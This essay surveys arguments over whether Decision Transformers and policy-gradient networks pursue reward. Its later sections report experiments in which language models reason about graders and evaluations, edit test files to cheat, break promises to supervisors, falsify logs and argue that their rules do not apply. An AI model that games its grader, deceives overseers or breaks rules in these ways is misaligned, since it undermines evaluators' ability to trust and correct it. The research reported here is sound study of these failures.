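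Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make a similar point in *Agents and Devices* about AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a great deal. The matching description of a Decision Transformer is "it is trying to score 20", though "it plays like the recorded players who scored 20" is almost as short, at least for someone who has the records.

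The goal-seeking and generative descriptions of the model often predict the same final score but different individual actions. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action game, the recorded players almost never chose the good action. A system trying to get a payoff of 1 would still choose it every time. The model chooses it half the time, as the generative description predicts.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start from a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and consider every level of success a system could have at pursuing it. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it. The observed policy is goal-directed to the extent that the best-fitting of these policies predicts its actions better than uniform guessing does. For a single choice among $n$ actions, the measure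 is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big]-\log\frac{1}{n},\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}$$

The parameter $\beta$ represents competence. When $\beta$ is zero, the policy $\pi_\beta$ chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. When $\beta$ is negative, it favours the worst action. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always moves towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

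In the two-action game, the formula gives the model a score of 0 for pursuing the payoff, because the model chooses each action half the time, as random guessing would predict. The recorded players score 0.64 because they consistently avoided the good action. MacDermott and colleagues mention an optional correction that would make such a score negative. With that correction, requesting a payoff of 1 raises the score from −0.64 to 0, which is a large change in behaviour but still well short of pursuing the payoff. The behavioural argument therefore holds only where the achieved return follows the request.

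### The network and its program as a thermostat

The network acts only through the program that runs it, so a proponent can also attribute the goal to the network and program together. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches on the heater when the room is too cold. In a Decision Transformer, the target return corresponds to the setting, the program that subtracts rewards from it makes the comparison, and the network corresponds to the heater.

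Suppose an operator asks for 90 points in Breakout, and the first half of the episode brings in 30 points instead of the usual 45. The network then receives a return-to-go of 60 instead of 45. If the recorded players who went on to score 60 from such a screen played differently from those who scored 45, the network's actions shift towards those of the higher scorers. A lucky start has the opposite effect. Once the total reaches 90, the return-to-go is zero and the network predicts the actions of players who scored no more points, whereas a reward maximiser would keep breaking bricks.

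This correction requires both the network and the program, and it also depends on the data. If hardly any recorded player collected 60 points in the time left, the response to that number depends on how the network generalises, and the network may not play any better.

Some related models lack this loop. In Lee and colleagues' multi-game version, the program picks a new target return at each step, weighted towards the highest that is plausible under the network's predictions. The target is not fixed, and doing well in the first half of a game does not lower it in the second. This system fits the thermostat comparison poorly and should behave more like a reward maximiser.

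A feedback loop gives a Decision Transformer only about as strong a claim to agency as a thermostat has. As Orseau and colleagues recount, Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. One can describe it as an agent ("make sure the temperature is close to the command") or as a reactive device ("if temperature is below the command, start heating"), and the descriptions are about equally simple. A stronger claim to agency has to rest on what the network can do.

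### Whether good prediction requires planning

A commenter under *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that larger models do more implicit planning, which means working out the consequences of actions inside the network without a separate search program. Memorised moves help little in a position that no record contains, so a network may have to work out where each move leads to predict what a strong player would do. The commenter adds that a large model could also plan openly, by writing out its thoughts before acting or by running for a few steps on dummy inputs. The commenter cites other game-playing systems as support but reports no test on a Decision Transformer.

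The best direct evidence of implicit planning comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each square much as a language model treats a word. Replacing the activations on a single square had an unusually large effect on the chosen move when a future move would land on that square. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe, a small model that reads the network's activations, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

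*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), by another team, repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles where the network seems to lose a correct solution. It concludes that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a planning mechanism that does not always determine its moves.

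These results make it plausible that a large Decision Transformer could plan, but Leela does not take a requested return as input. Looking ahead could also help a model predict bad play, because it is easier to predict how a weak player will lose after finding the trap that the player is about to miss. If Marks is right that a Decision Transformer imitates past episodes, any internal planning would likewise help it imitate them.

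*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a more theoretical argument for inferring what an agent knows from how well it performs. Its procedure mixes two changes to an environment in varying proportions and records the proportion at which an optimal decision-maker switches from one action to another. That switching point helps to recover the causal model behind the choices. The procedure needs a policy that responds optimally to each change, and a high score in one unchanging game does not show that a network can respond this way.

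### Which part counts as an agent

Researchers have not agreed on what makes something an agent. David Abel of Google DeepMind compares the concept to "computation" before Alan Turing defined it, according to Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (2026). Several definitions are still precise enough to apply to a Decision Transformer, and the results differ for the frozen network, the running system and the process that produces the network.

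Orseau and colleagues judge a system from its actions alone. They compare two explanations of what it did, one as an agent with a goal and one as a device that reacts to its inputs. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent and device explanations assign to the observed actions. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanation is a table that gives the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell in front. The agent explanation is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons but makes some mistakes.

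When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. They also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Running in circles and following walls both looked like the behaviour of a device.

Another run is more relevant to Decision Transformers. The triangle first seemed to head for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. With a single fixed goal, the device explanation fitted better, but when Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change, the agent explanation fitted much better. Whether a Decision Transformer looks like an agent similarly depends on which goals an observer considers. An observer who allows only "get the highest score" will find its play hard to explain when the operator varies the target. Allowing goals such as "score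 20" and "score 50" as well could make the same play look purposeful. The test uses only actions, so it applies to the network and program together.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such tests look only at what a system does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water very well, but nobody would call it an agent. By their definition, an agent is a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which would not change if the pipe were wider. In their example, a mouse on an icy grid goes right because the cheese is there 90% of the time, but it would go left if it learned that the cheese had moved there.

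An existing thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that neither a thermostat nor, in general, a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is an agent. They do not discuss Decision Transformers, but the test is easy to apply to them. Suppose someone reverses the paddle controls in Breakout. The frozen network keeps choosing the moves that used to work, so the paddle goes the wrong way and the network stops scoring. The program keeps giving it a large return-to-go, but the network responds with more moves suited to the old controls.

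The running system copes better with a change in the size of rewards. If each brick earns twice the reward, the return-to-go falls twice as fast, and the system may ease off after half as many bricks, just as a thermostat with a stronger heater switches off sooner. But in both cases the rule that turns readings into actions stays the same, and Kenton and colleagues require the rule itself to change.

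A frozen network could still pass if it learned within an episode. It reads a history of recent steps, so if its training data included games with normal and reversed controls, it might detect which kind it was playing and adjust. The commenter under Marks's post describes a comparable test on rodents, in which psychologists move the reward to another part of a maze and see whether the animal goes to the new spot after finding it there once. A researcher could likewise reverse the controls halfway through an episode and count how many steps the network takes to recover.

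The verdict also changes if the system includes the people and software that produce the network. After the controls change, they can record new games and train a new network, and a request for 90 will then favour moves that earned 90 under the new controls. This larger process adapts, so it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on a thermostat together with its designers, and on reinforcement learning training as a whole. They say simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Retraining on the old records would not help, because it would produce much the same network. The optimisation step by itself adapts only to changes in the data or the loss, so its goal, if it has one, is accurate prediction.

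A system can therefore have one goal at a small scale and another at a larger one. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic methods, in which an "actor" chooses actions to get high reward estimates from a "critic", whose own objective is to estimate accurately. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest, in their view, that the system is not trying to influence reward. Someone who looks only at a Decision Transformer's loss could similarly wrongly conclude that it is not pursuing the requested return. But Kenton and colleagues concede that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the model includes.

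Some definitions also require planning or competence in unfamiliar settings. Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, prefers the neutral word "policy", but accepts that a network is agentic if it plans internally towards a goal it represents. A reviewer of the post defines an agent algorithmically as something that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. The reviewer also gives an axiomatic definition, under which an agent effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, meaning that it does well in many different environments. The reviewer thinks both definitions fit a whole reinforcement learning system better than a trained policy. Whether the policy alone qualifies depends on whether it can learn from reward while it runs, without changes to its weights.

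| Definition | Frozen network | Running system with a target | Recording play and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional stance | no particular score to attribute until someone enters a target | yes, where returns follow requests | yes, though the goal depends on where one draws the boundary |
| Adapts its policy when its actions have different effects | no, unless it learns within an episode | no, with the same exception | yes, if someone records new play |
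| Learns a model, plans and carries out the plan | not shown | not shown | learns, but need not plan |
| Pursues a goal in many unknown environments | no | only where the environment resembles the data | only if new records contain enough success |

The Trajectory Transformer fits the algorithmic definition better than the Decision Transformer does, because it plans explicitly through search. The frozen model still cannot learn a new environment.

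### Turning a sequence model into a maximiser

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, an online post, describes an even simpler way to add maximisation. A developer trains a transformer on sequences of actions, states and rewards, including the total reward still to come. At run time, a program has the model predict the total future reward after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The post concludes that it is fairly easy to make a language model act as an agent for a specific task. It calls the result an evidential decision theorist because the program picks the action that would be the best evidence of high utility, whereas a causal decision theorist would count only what the action causes.

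The post presents the Decision Transformer, which does not compare the predicted payoffs of actions, as a faster variant that gives up some performance, but the difference is large in the two-action game. A program that compares the predicted payoffs, 0.99 and 0.01, always takes the good action, while the Decision Transformer takes it half the time. Both use the same records, so the maximising comes from the comparison.

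Even the comparing program can fall short of the best policy, because its predictions describe what happened when the recorded players kept playing as usual. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of two opening moves, the recorded players averaged 0.10 points per later step after the better opening and 0.25 after the worse one, so the program chooses the worse one. If it had chosen the better one, it would have played much better than the recorded players did and could have earned a full point at every later step.

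A comment under the post raises another problem with the predictions. Suppose the program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and the model wrongly predicts that taking the ten will yield nothing. The program always takes the five, so the model never gets data on taking the ten, and the error persists. The usual remedy is to train the model on choices that include some randomness. The commenter accepts that picking the action with the highest predicted utility seems to give an evidential decision theorist, but concludes that the papers the post draws on add nothing new about how to build one.

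The post's author expects agents of this kind to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and warns that people cannot rely on language models never becoming agent-like. The post offers no experiment on power-seeking, and its author also expects such agents to lag behind ordinary language models because they need special training for each task. The post's construction shows that a network trained on prediction can be a component of a maximiser, but it does not show that the network, or a Decision Transformer that uses it, is already a maximiser.

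### Scoring low on request

Unlike a reward maximiser, a Decision Transformer that follows its requests will score badly when an operator asks for a low score. Critics of the agent view therefore reply that the system pursues a number someone has given it, which happens to refer to reward.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure makes the reply precise. Suppose a model can choose among three options that pay 0, 1 and 2, and always delivers the payoff requested. The formula gives these values:

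| Request | Goal-directedness towards a high payoff | Goal-directedness towards matching the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| always 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| always 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0, 1 and 2 equally often | 0 | 1.10 |

The top row looks odd because the measure counts consistently avoiding a payoff as just as goal-directed as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. If the operator only requests a return of 2, the model's behaviour can't show which of the two goals it has. Varying the request separates them completely. Most benchmark runs use high targets, so a good benchmark score alone is little evidence of which goal fits better.

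Proponents can accept these figures and still call the system an agent. A chess teacher who plans to lose narrowly to a pupil is pursuing a goal, and may need more skill than one who plays to win. Proponents could even define a new reward for landing close to the requested score and say that the system maximises it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts among the field's dogmas the idea that every goal amounts to maximising some reward signal. Here, the redefinition would change which reward is under discussion, because a system that maximises closeness to a requested score of 20 has no reason to prefer 90.

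Errors could give further evidence. If a network had come to treat reward itself as something to obtain, it should overshoot low requests more often than it undershoots them. When asked for 20, for example, it should score 35 more often than 5. An ideal predictor would not have this bias if the data contained plenty of episodes at 20. But a network could also score too high because it had learned too little about weak play, so researchers would have to compare models trained on different mixtures of good and bad players.

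## How reward acts on a policy trained by gradient updates

A Decision Transformer receives a reward figure as input at every step, but its training does not multiply the updates by reward. Policy gradient methods scale every weight update by reward, though the network normally does not receive reward as input. Alex Turner and Sam Ringer, who write about AI alignment, argue that neither method is guaranteed by definition to produce a system that wants reward.

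### The policy gradient and one update

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return $J(\theta)$ is the sum, over all possible trajectories $\tau$, of each trajectory's probability times its return. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises it:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),\qquad \nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

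The second formula follows from the first because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum of terms for the policy's actions and terms for the environment's responses, and the weights affect only the action terms. A program can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled episodes without a model of the environment, which is why people call such methods model-free.

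REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, runs an episode and then changes the weights by $\alpha R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, as it does in behaviour cloning. Reward scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it.

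Brandfonbrener and colleagues' game, in which the good action pays 1 with a probability of 99% and the bad action with a probability of 1%, makes a small example. Suppose the policy has a single weight $\theta$ and chooses the good action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ after the good action and $-p$ after the bad one. Start at $\theta = 0$, where $p$ is 50%, with a learning rate of 1. If the policy tries the good action and earns 1, $\theta$ rises by $1 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.5$, and the probability of choosing the good action rises to 62%. The other cases are:

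| Action tried | Payoff | Chance of this case | Change in $\theta$ | Change with a baseline of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 1 | 49.5% | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| good | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | −0.25 |
| bad | 1 | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| bad | 0 | 49.5% | 0 | +0.25 |

In the third row, a lucky payoff pushes the policy the wrong way, but such cases are rare and the average change is +0.245. The last column shows a common refinement that subtracts the average payoff from the reward before scaling the update. This keeps the average change the same but makes the individual updates smaller, and a payoff of 0 now affects the weights too.

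If the policy started out choosing the good action 1% of the time, as the recorded players did, about 110 updates of average size would bring it to 50%, and about 110 more would bring it to 99%. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a payoff of 1 stays at 50% however long it trains on the old records. The policy gradient can pass 50% because it learns from new attempts. With payoffs of 0 and 1, scaling updates by reward on the old records alone would also stop at 50%, because it amounts to copying the attempts with a payoff of 1.

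In longer episodes, the program usually scales each action's update by the return-to-go instead of the whole return, since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. This is the same number that a Decision Transformer reads. For one recorded step, the two training updates are proportional to

$$\text{Decision Transformer: } \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\hat R_t)\qquad\quad \text{Policy gradient: } \hat R_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

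Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor to REINFORCE, replaces the return-to-go with an estimate of the advantage and limits how much one batch of episodes can change the policy. The estimate usually comes from a second network or a second output of the policy network. The policy still chooses actions from the state alone.

The same scheme applies to language models. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the model as the agent and writing a response as an episode. A reward $R(x, y)$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$, for example with automatic checks or a task-specific measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on people's judgements of responses, then use its scores to train the language model, usually with a KL penalty. The score goes to the program that updates the weights, and the language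 model does not receive it as input unless someone puts it in the prompt.

### Where reward enters

In value-based methods, reward enters through the error in an estimate. In slides on reinforcement learning and motivation, de Font Reaulx writes the temporal-difference error as

$$\delta=[\,r+V(s')\,]-V(s)$$

where $V$ is the estimated future reward from a state. If the estimate for the current state is 0.5, the next reward is 0 and the estimate for the next state is 0.8, the error is 0.3, and the method raises the first estimate. Q-learning does the same for pairs of states and actions, using the best available action in the next state. A model-based method predicts what would follow from several possible actions and computes the reward of each predicted future before it acts.

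| Method | Where reward enters | What the running system works with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | as an input beside the state | the return still requested |
| REINFORCE, PPO | as a multiplier on weight updates | the state only |
| Q-learning | in the target for a value estimate | an estimated return for each action |
| Model-based planning | as a quantity computed while planning | predicted rewards of possible futures |

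The table shows that the Decision Transformer, unlike the policy gradient network, takes a reward figure as input. People tend to describe the two approaches the other way round, with reinforcement learning as giving a system reward and sequence modelling as mere prediction. In reply to a commenter, Ringer accepts that Decision Transformers do "get" reward, since it is explicitly an input, but he still classes them as generative models rather than systems that want it.

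The systems in the lower two rows come closer to reward maximisation in the usual sense, because they compare actions by expected reward while running. This comparison still depends on learned estimates, which may be wrong.

### Turner and Ringer on what reward does

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any thought about reward. In Turner's example, a person going for pizza with friends thinks about the company, the way to the shop and how to pay. The taste of the pizza releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens those thoughts. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and repeated episodes could produce someone who cares about reward itself.

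Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button press strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". If the robot later learns that the button changes its own future behaviour, Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button, because its training so far has not strengthened decisions made in order to press it. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish might avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to care about something else.

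Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems with high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally try to maximise it. This shows that selecting for a quantity does not by itself produce a system that pursues it, but leaves open how often such a system results in practice.

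*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) bases the argument on the order of events in training. The network acts for several episodes, a reward function then scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Ringer asks readers to imagine that the network is conscious. It would wake without memories, act, and fall unconscious, then wake again with slightly altered habits, without ever receiving anything. He prefers to compare training to breeding dogs, rather than to the familiar example of teaching a dog to sit for biscuits. A trainer asks 100 dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do, so later dogs sit although none ever got a biscuit.

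Ringer's main example is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent kept running right instead of going to the coin. Ringer's explanation is that training had strengthened "go right" as much as "go to the coin", because the two always led to the same reward. If one assumes instead that the agent wanted reward, or the coin, its behavior looks like a sudden change of goal.

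A commenter under Ringer's essay objects that the policy and the value estimate often share layers of one network. Since the value estimate is trained on reward, the shared layers can carry information about expected reward even though, as Ringer says, the network doesn't receive reward as an input at run time. Researchers have to examine or alter the network to find out whether this information affects its actions.

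*Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* extends the argument to other kinds of training. Turner notes that textbooks called trained policies "agents" by 1995, before deep learning, so the word wasn't based on any finding about which updates produce planning. He asks why PPO's updates should produce planning in a transformer when updates from text prediction do not. He finds weak evidence that PPO's updates might, including the resemblance between reinforcement learning and learning in the brain, and the way a policy's behaviour affects its later training data. On balance, he leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning combines abilities from pretraining and directs them towards goals. But he warns that a model trained only to predict text could also seek power.

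Under this third position, whether a Decision Transformer has a goal depends on the computation the network learned, so neither its supervised training nor its reward input proves either side of the argument right. The position also makes few predictions until someone specifies which computations a given kind of training tends to strengthen.

### Objections to the argument

Turner's essay is about model-free policy gradients, as he made explicit in a 2023 note. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a forum question about the dispute, attributes to the writer gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. Critics say these other algorithms cover most of the cases that matter. A system that plans with predicted rewards searches for high reward each time it acts, and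 people and capable language models can plan.

Turner agrees about the extreme case, AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For real systems, he asks how much of the optimisation comes from an explicit search for reward. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches through future moves but evaluates most of the positions it reaches with a trained network, so he does not count the whole system as optimising reward. His critics could reply that the network estimates who will win, which is what the reward measures. The two sides disagree partly about whether pursuing a good estimate of reward counts as pursuing reward.

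The distinction between model-free and model-based algorithms is also less firm than it looks. A model-free method such as PPO might train a network containing a planner that aims at reward, and a model-based method might learn something that does not aim at reward. The training algorithm alone therefore does not determine what the trained network does. Turner makes this point himself, and it is also an argument against the restriction to model-free methods.

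Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest expected return, but the proofs typically assume that the learner tries every action in every state repeatedly. A robot that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner observes that if these conditions held for people, anyone who could reach an extremely rewarding drug would end up travelling across the world to take it. If a policy gradient network never tries an action, that action's payoff cannot affect its updates.

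Another reply is that researchers try many algorithms, architectures and settings, and keep those that produce high-scoring systems. This selection may favour methods that yield more effective reward maximisers, even if each weight update only strengthens past behaviour. One proponent predicts that a maze-solver trained with Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose method, would look more like a maximiser than the agents Langosco and colleagues trained to study misdirected goals. Turner's answer about red objects applies here too, because researchers who select for high scores on a benchmark also select for anything that accompanies high scores there. Fewer of these coincidences hold across more varied tasks, so the reply gets stronger as researchers broaden their benchmarks.

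A language model reads about reward functions, graders and reinforcement learning during pretraining. If it later reasons about what the grader will reward and then scores well, the update can strengthen that reasoning. This objection has changed Turner's view more than any other. In 2022 he argued that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward for updates to strengthen, much as children come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He has since conceded the point and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, partly because a model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward.

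Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason why "do what scores well" might prevail over more specific habits. Training strengthens widely applicable patterns of thought more often, and this one applies to every training task. An AI that wants high scores only as a means to a hidden long-term goal shares this advantage, but it needs an extra step of reasoning to connect that goal to scoring well. The step might fade if training never uses it.

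A model can also seek high scores without valuing them for their own sake. One writer who broadly agrees with Turner imagines aliens who train a captive human to predict alien text by operating on the captive's brain after each mistake. If the aliens leave the answers in view, the captive may copy them to avoid surgery, and will look like an excellent predictor until the answers are gone.

Turner still distinguishes pursuing the reward signal itself from finding unintended ways to complete a task, such as writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. People call both "reward hacking". He would count a system as a reward optimiser if, across varied tasks, it chose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, and also tried to influence the signal, for example by tampering with the grader. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement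 learning will not spontaneously produce such a system. As evidence, he cites a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

### Whether language models come to aim at the grader

Recent experiments mostly test whether a model's behaviour depends on which answers it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the program or model that scores them. This is a weaker condition than Turner's definition. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used invented documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. Because the researchers planted these beliefs, the experiment showed that a model can act on information about a grader, but not that ordinary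 training leads it to do so.

Reward labels alone do not determine what a model learns. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a model wrote solutions to coding tasks under a prompt that encouraged cheating. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them without that prompt. According to Azarbal's summary, the model could still become more likely to cheat, even on tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

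The training examples included the model's reasoning as well as its answers. About 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that one of the tests was wrong. One plausible explanation is that training strengthened attention to the tests along with the honest code. This fits Turner's view that an update strengthens whatever produced the output. It also matters for methods that clone successful trajectories, because filtering by outcome does not remove bad reasoning that happened to lead to a good result. The traces cannot fully account for the effect, though, since about half of them never mentioned a test.

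Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for a similar change during large-scale reinforcement learning. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. During a stretch of capabilities training, the share of responses that said the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although training had included no such tasks. Metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, also rose on capability evaluations.

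Metagaming also increased on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. On a question-answering task, the model's awareness of evaluation increased over training when high scores would block its deployment, but not when low scores would. In one response the model wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

Safety training had mixed effects on this reasoning. The table compares the last checkpoint from the capabilities training with the deployed model:

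| Task | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding task that cannot be solved | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the apparent success in the last row may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it learned to stop writing down its metagaming. They could not determine its motives from its reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the same difficulty with the late checkpoint, whose layered speculation about what its testers want it to think could be interpreted in almost any way. A model that writes about reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well,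 repeating what it has read about AIs, or pursuing reward for some further purpose.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided having to interpret the reasoning by changing a model's beliefs and measuring its actions. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which behaviour depends causally on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts stating that the grader rewards some feature $f$ while another authority, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a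 shorter account of the work, write the measure as

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other authority. The swap matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes a feature might reasonably infer that users like it too. The researchers used documents instead of simply stating the preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognised a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so.

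The first features were coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the later checkpoints favored the grader over every other authority more strongly than the earlier ones did. When two other authorities disagreed, the gap changed comparatively little, so a growing tendency to absorb documents or obey authority does not fully explain the result. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer agentic ones.

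In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

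The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed its behaviour little. The opposite belief had a large effect, making it keep its promise even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

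To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. On the other three evaluations, it gave slightly negative results for the user-pleasing model when users and the grader disagreed. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. But someone who got a similar result from an unfamiliar model would not know whether the model or the method was responsible.

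They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the test files. The grader gap on one style feature, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than a trick for passing tests. The smaller change in Kimi is harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

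Cheating and reward-seeking can also occur separately. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may have learned to skip difficult tests without reasoning about the grader, and a model that seeks reward may behave well wherever the grader rewards good behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how readily reward can make cheating a habit. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

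Versions first trained on a written set of principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat on coding tasks. They still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, so the cheating did not fully carry over from code. When the same researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics, the models with principles argued that their rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without principles. Reward had made the forbidden behavior more likely, and the models' reasoning changed to allow it, which can happen without a model wanting reward. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training may be one factor behind incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke rules they knew.

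There is less evidence from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for two of its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, researchers found distinct internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. When they suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Of these results, this comes closest to showing that a network uses an internal representation of its grader to earn reward. However, the intervention may have disturbed other computations too, and a representation of the grader could serve many goals.

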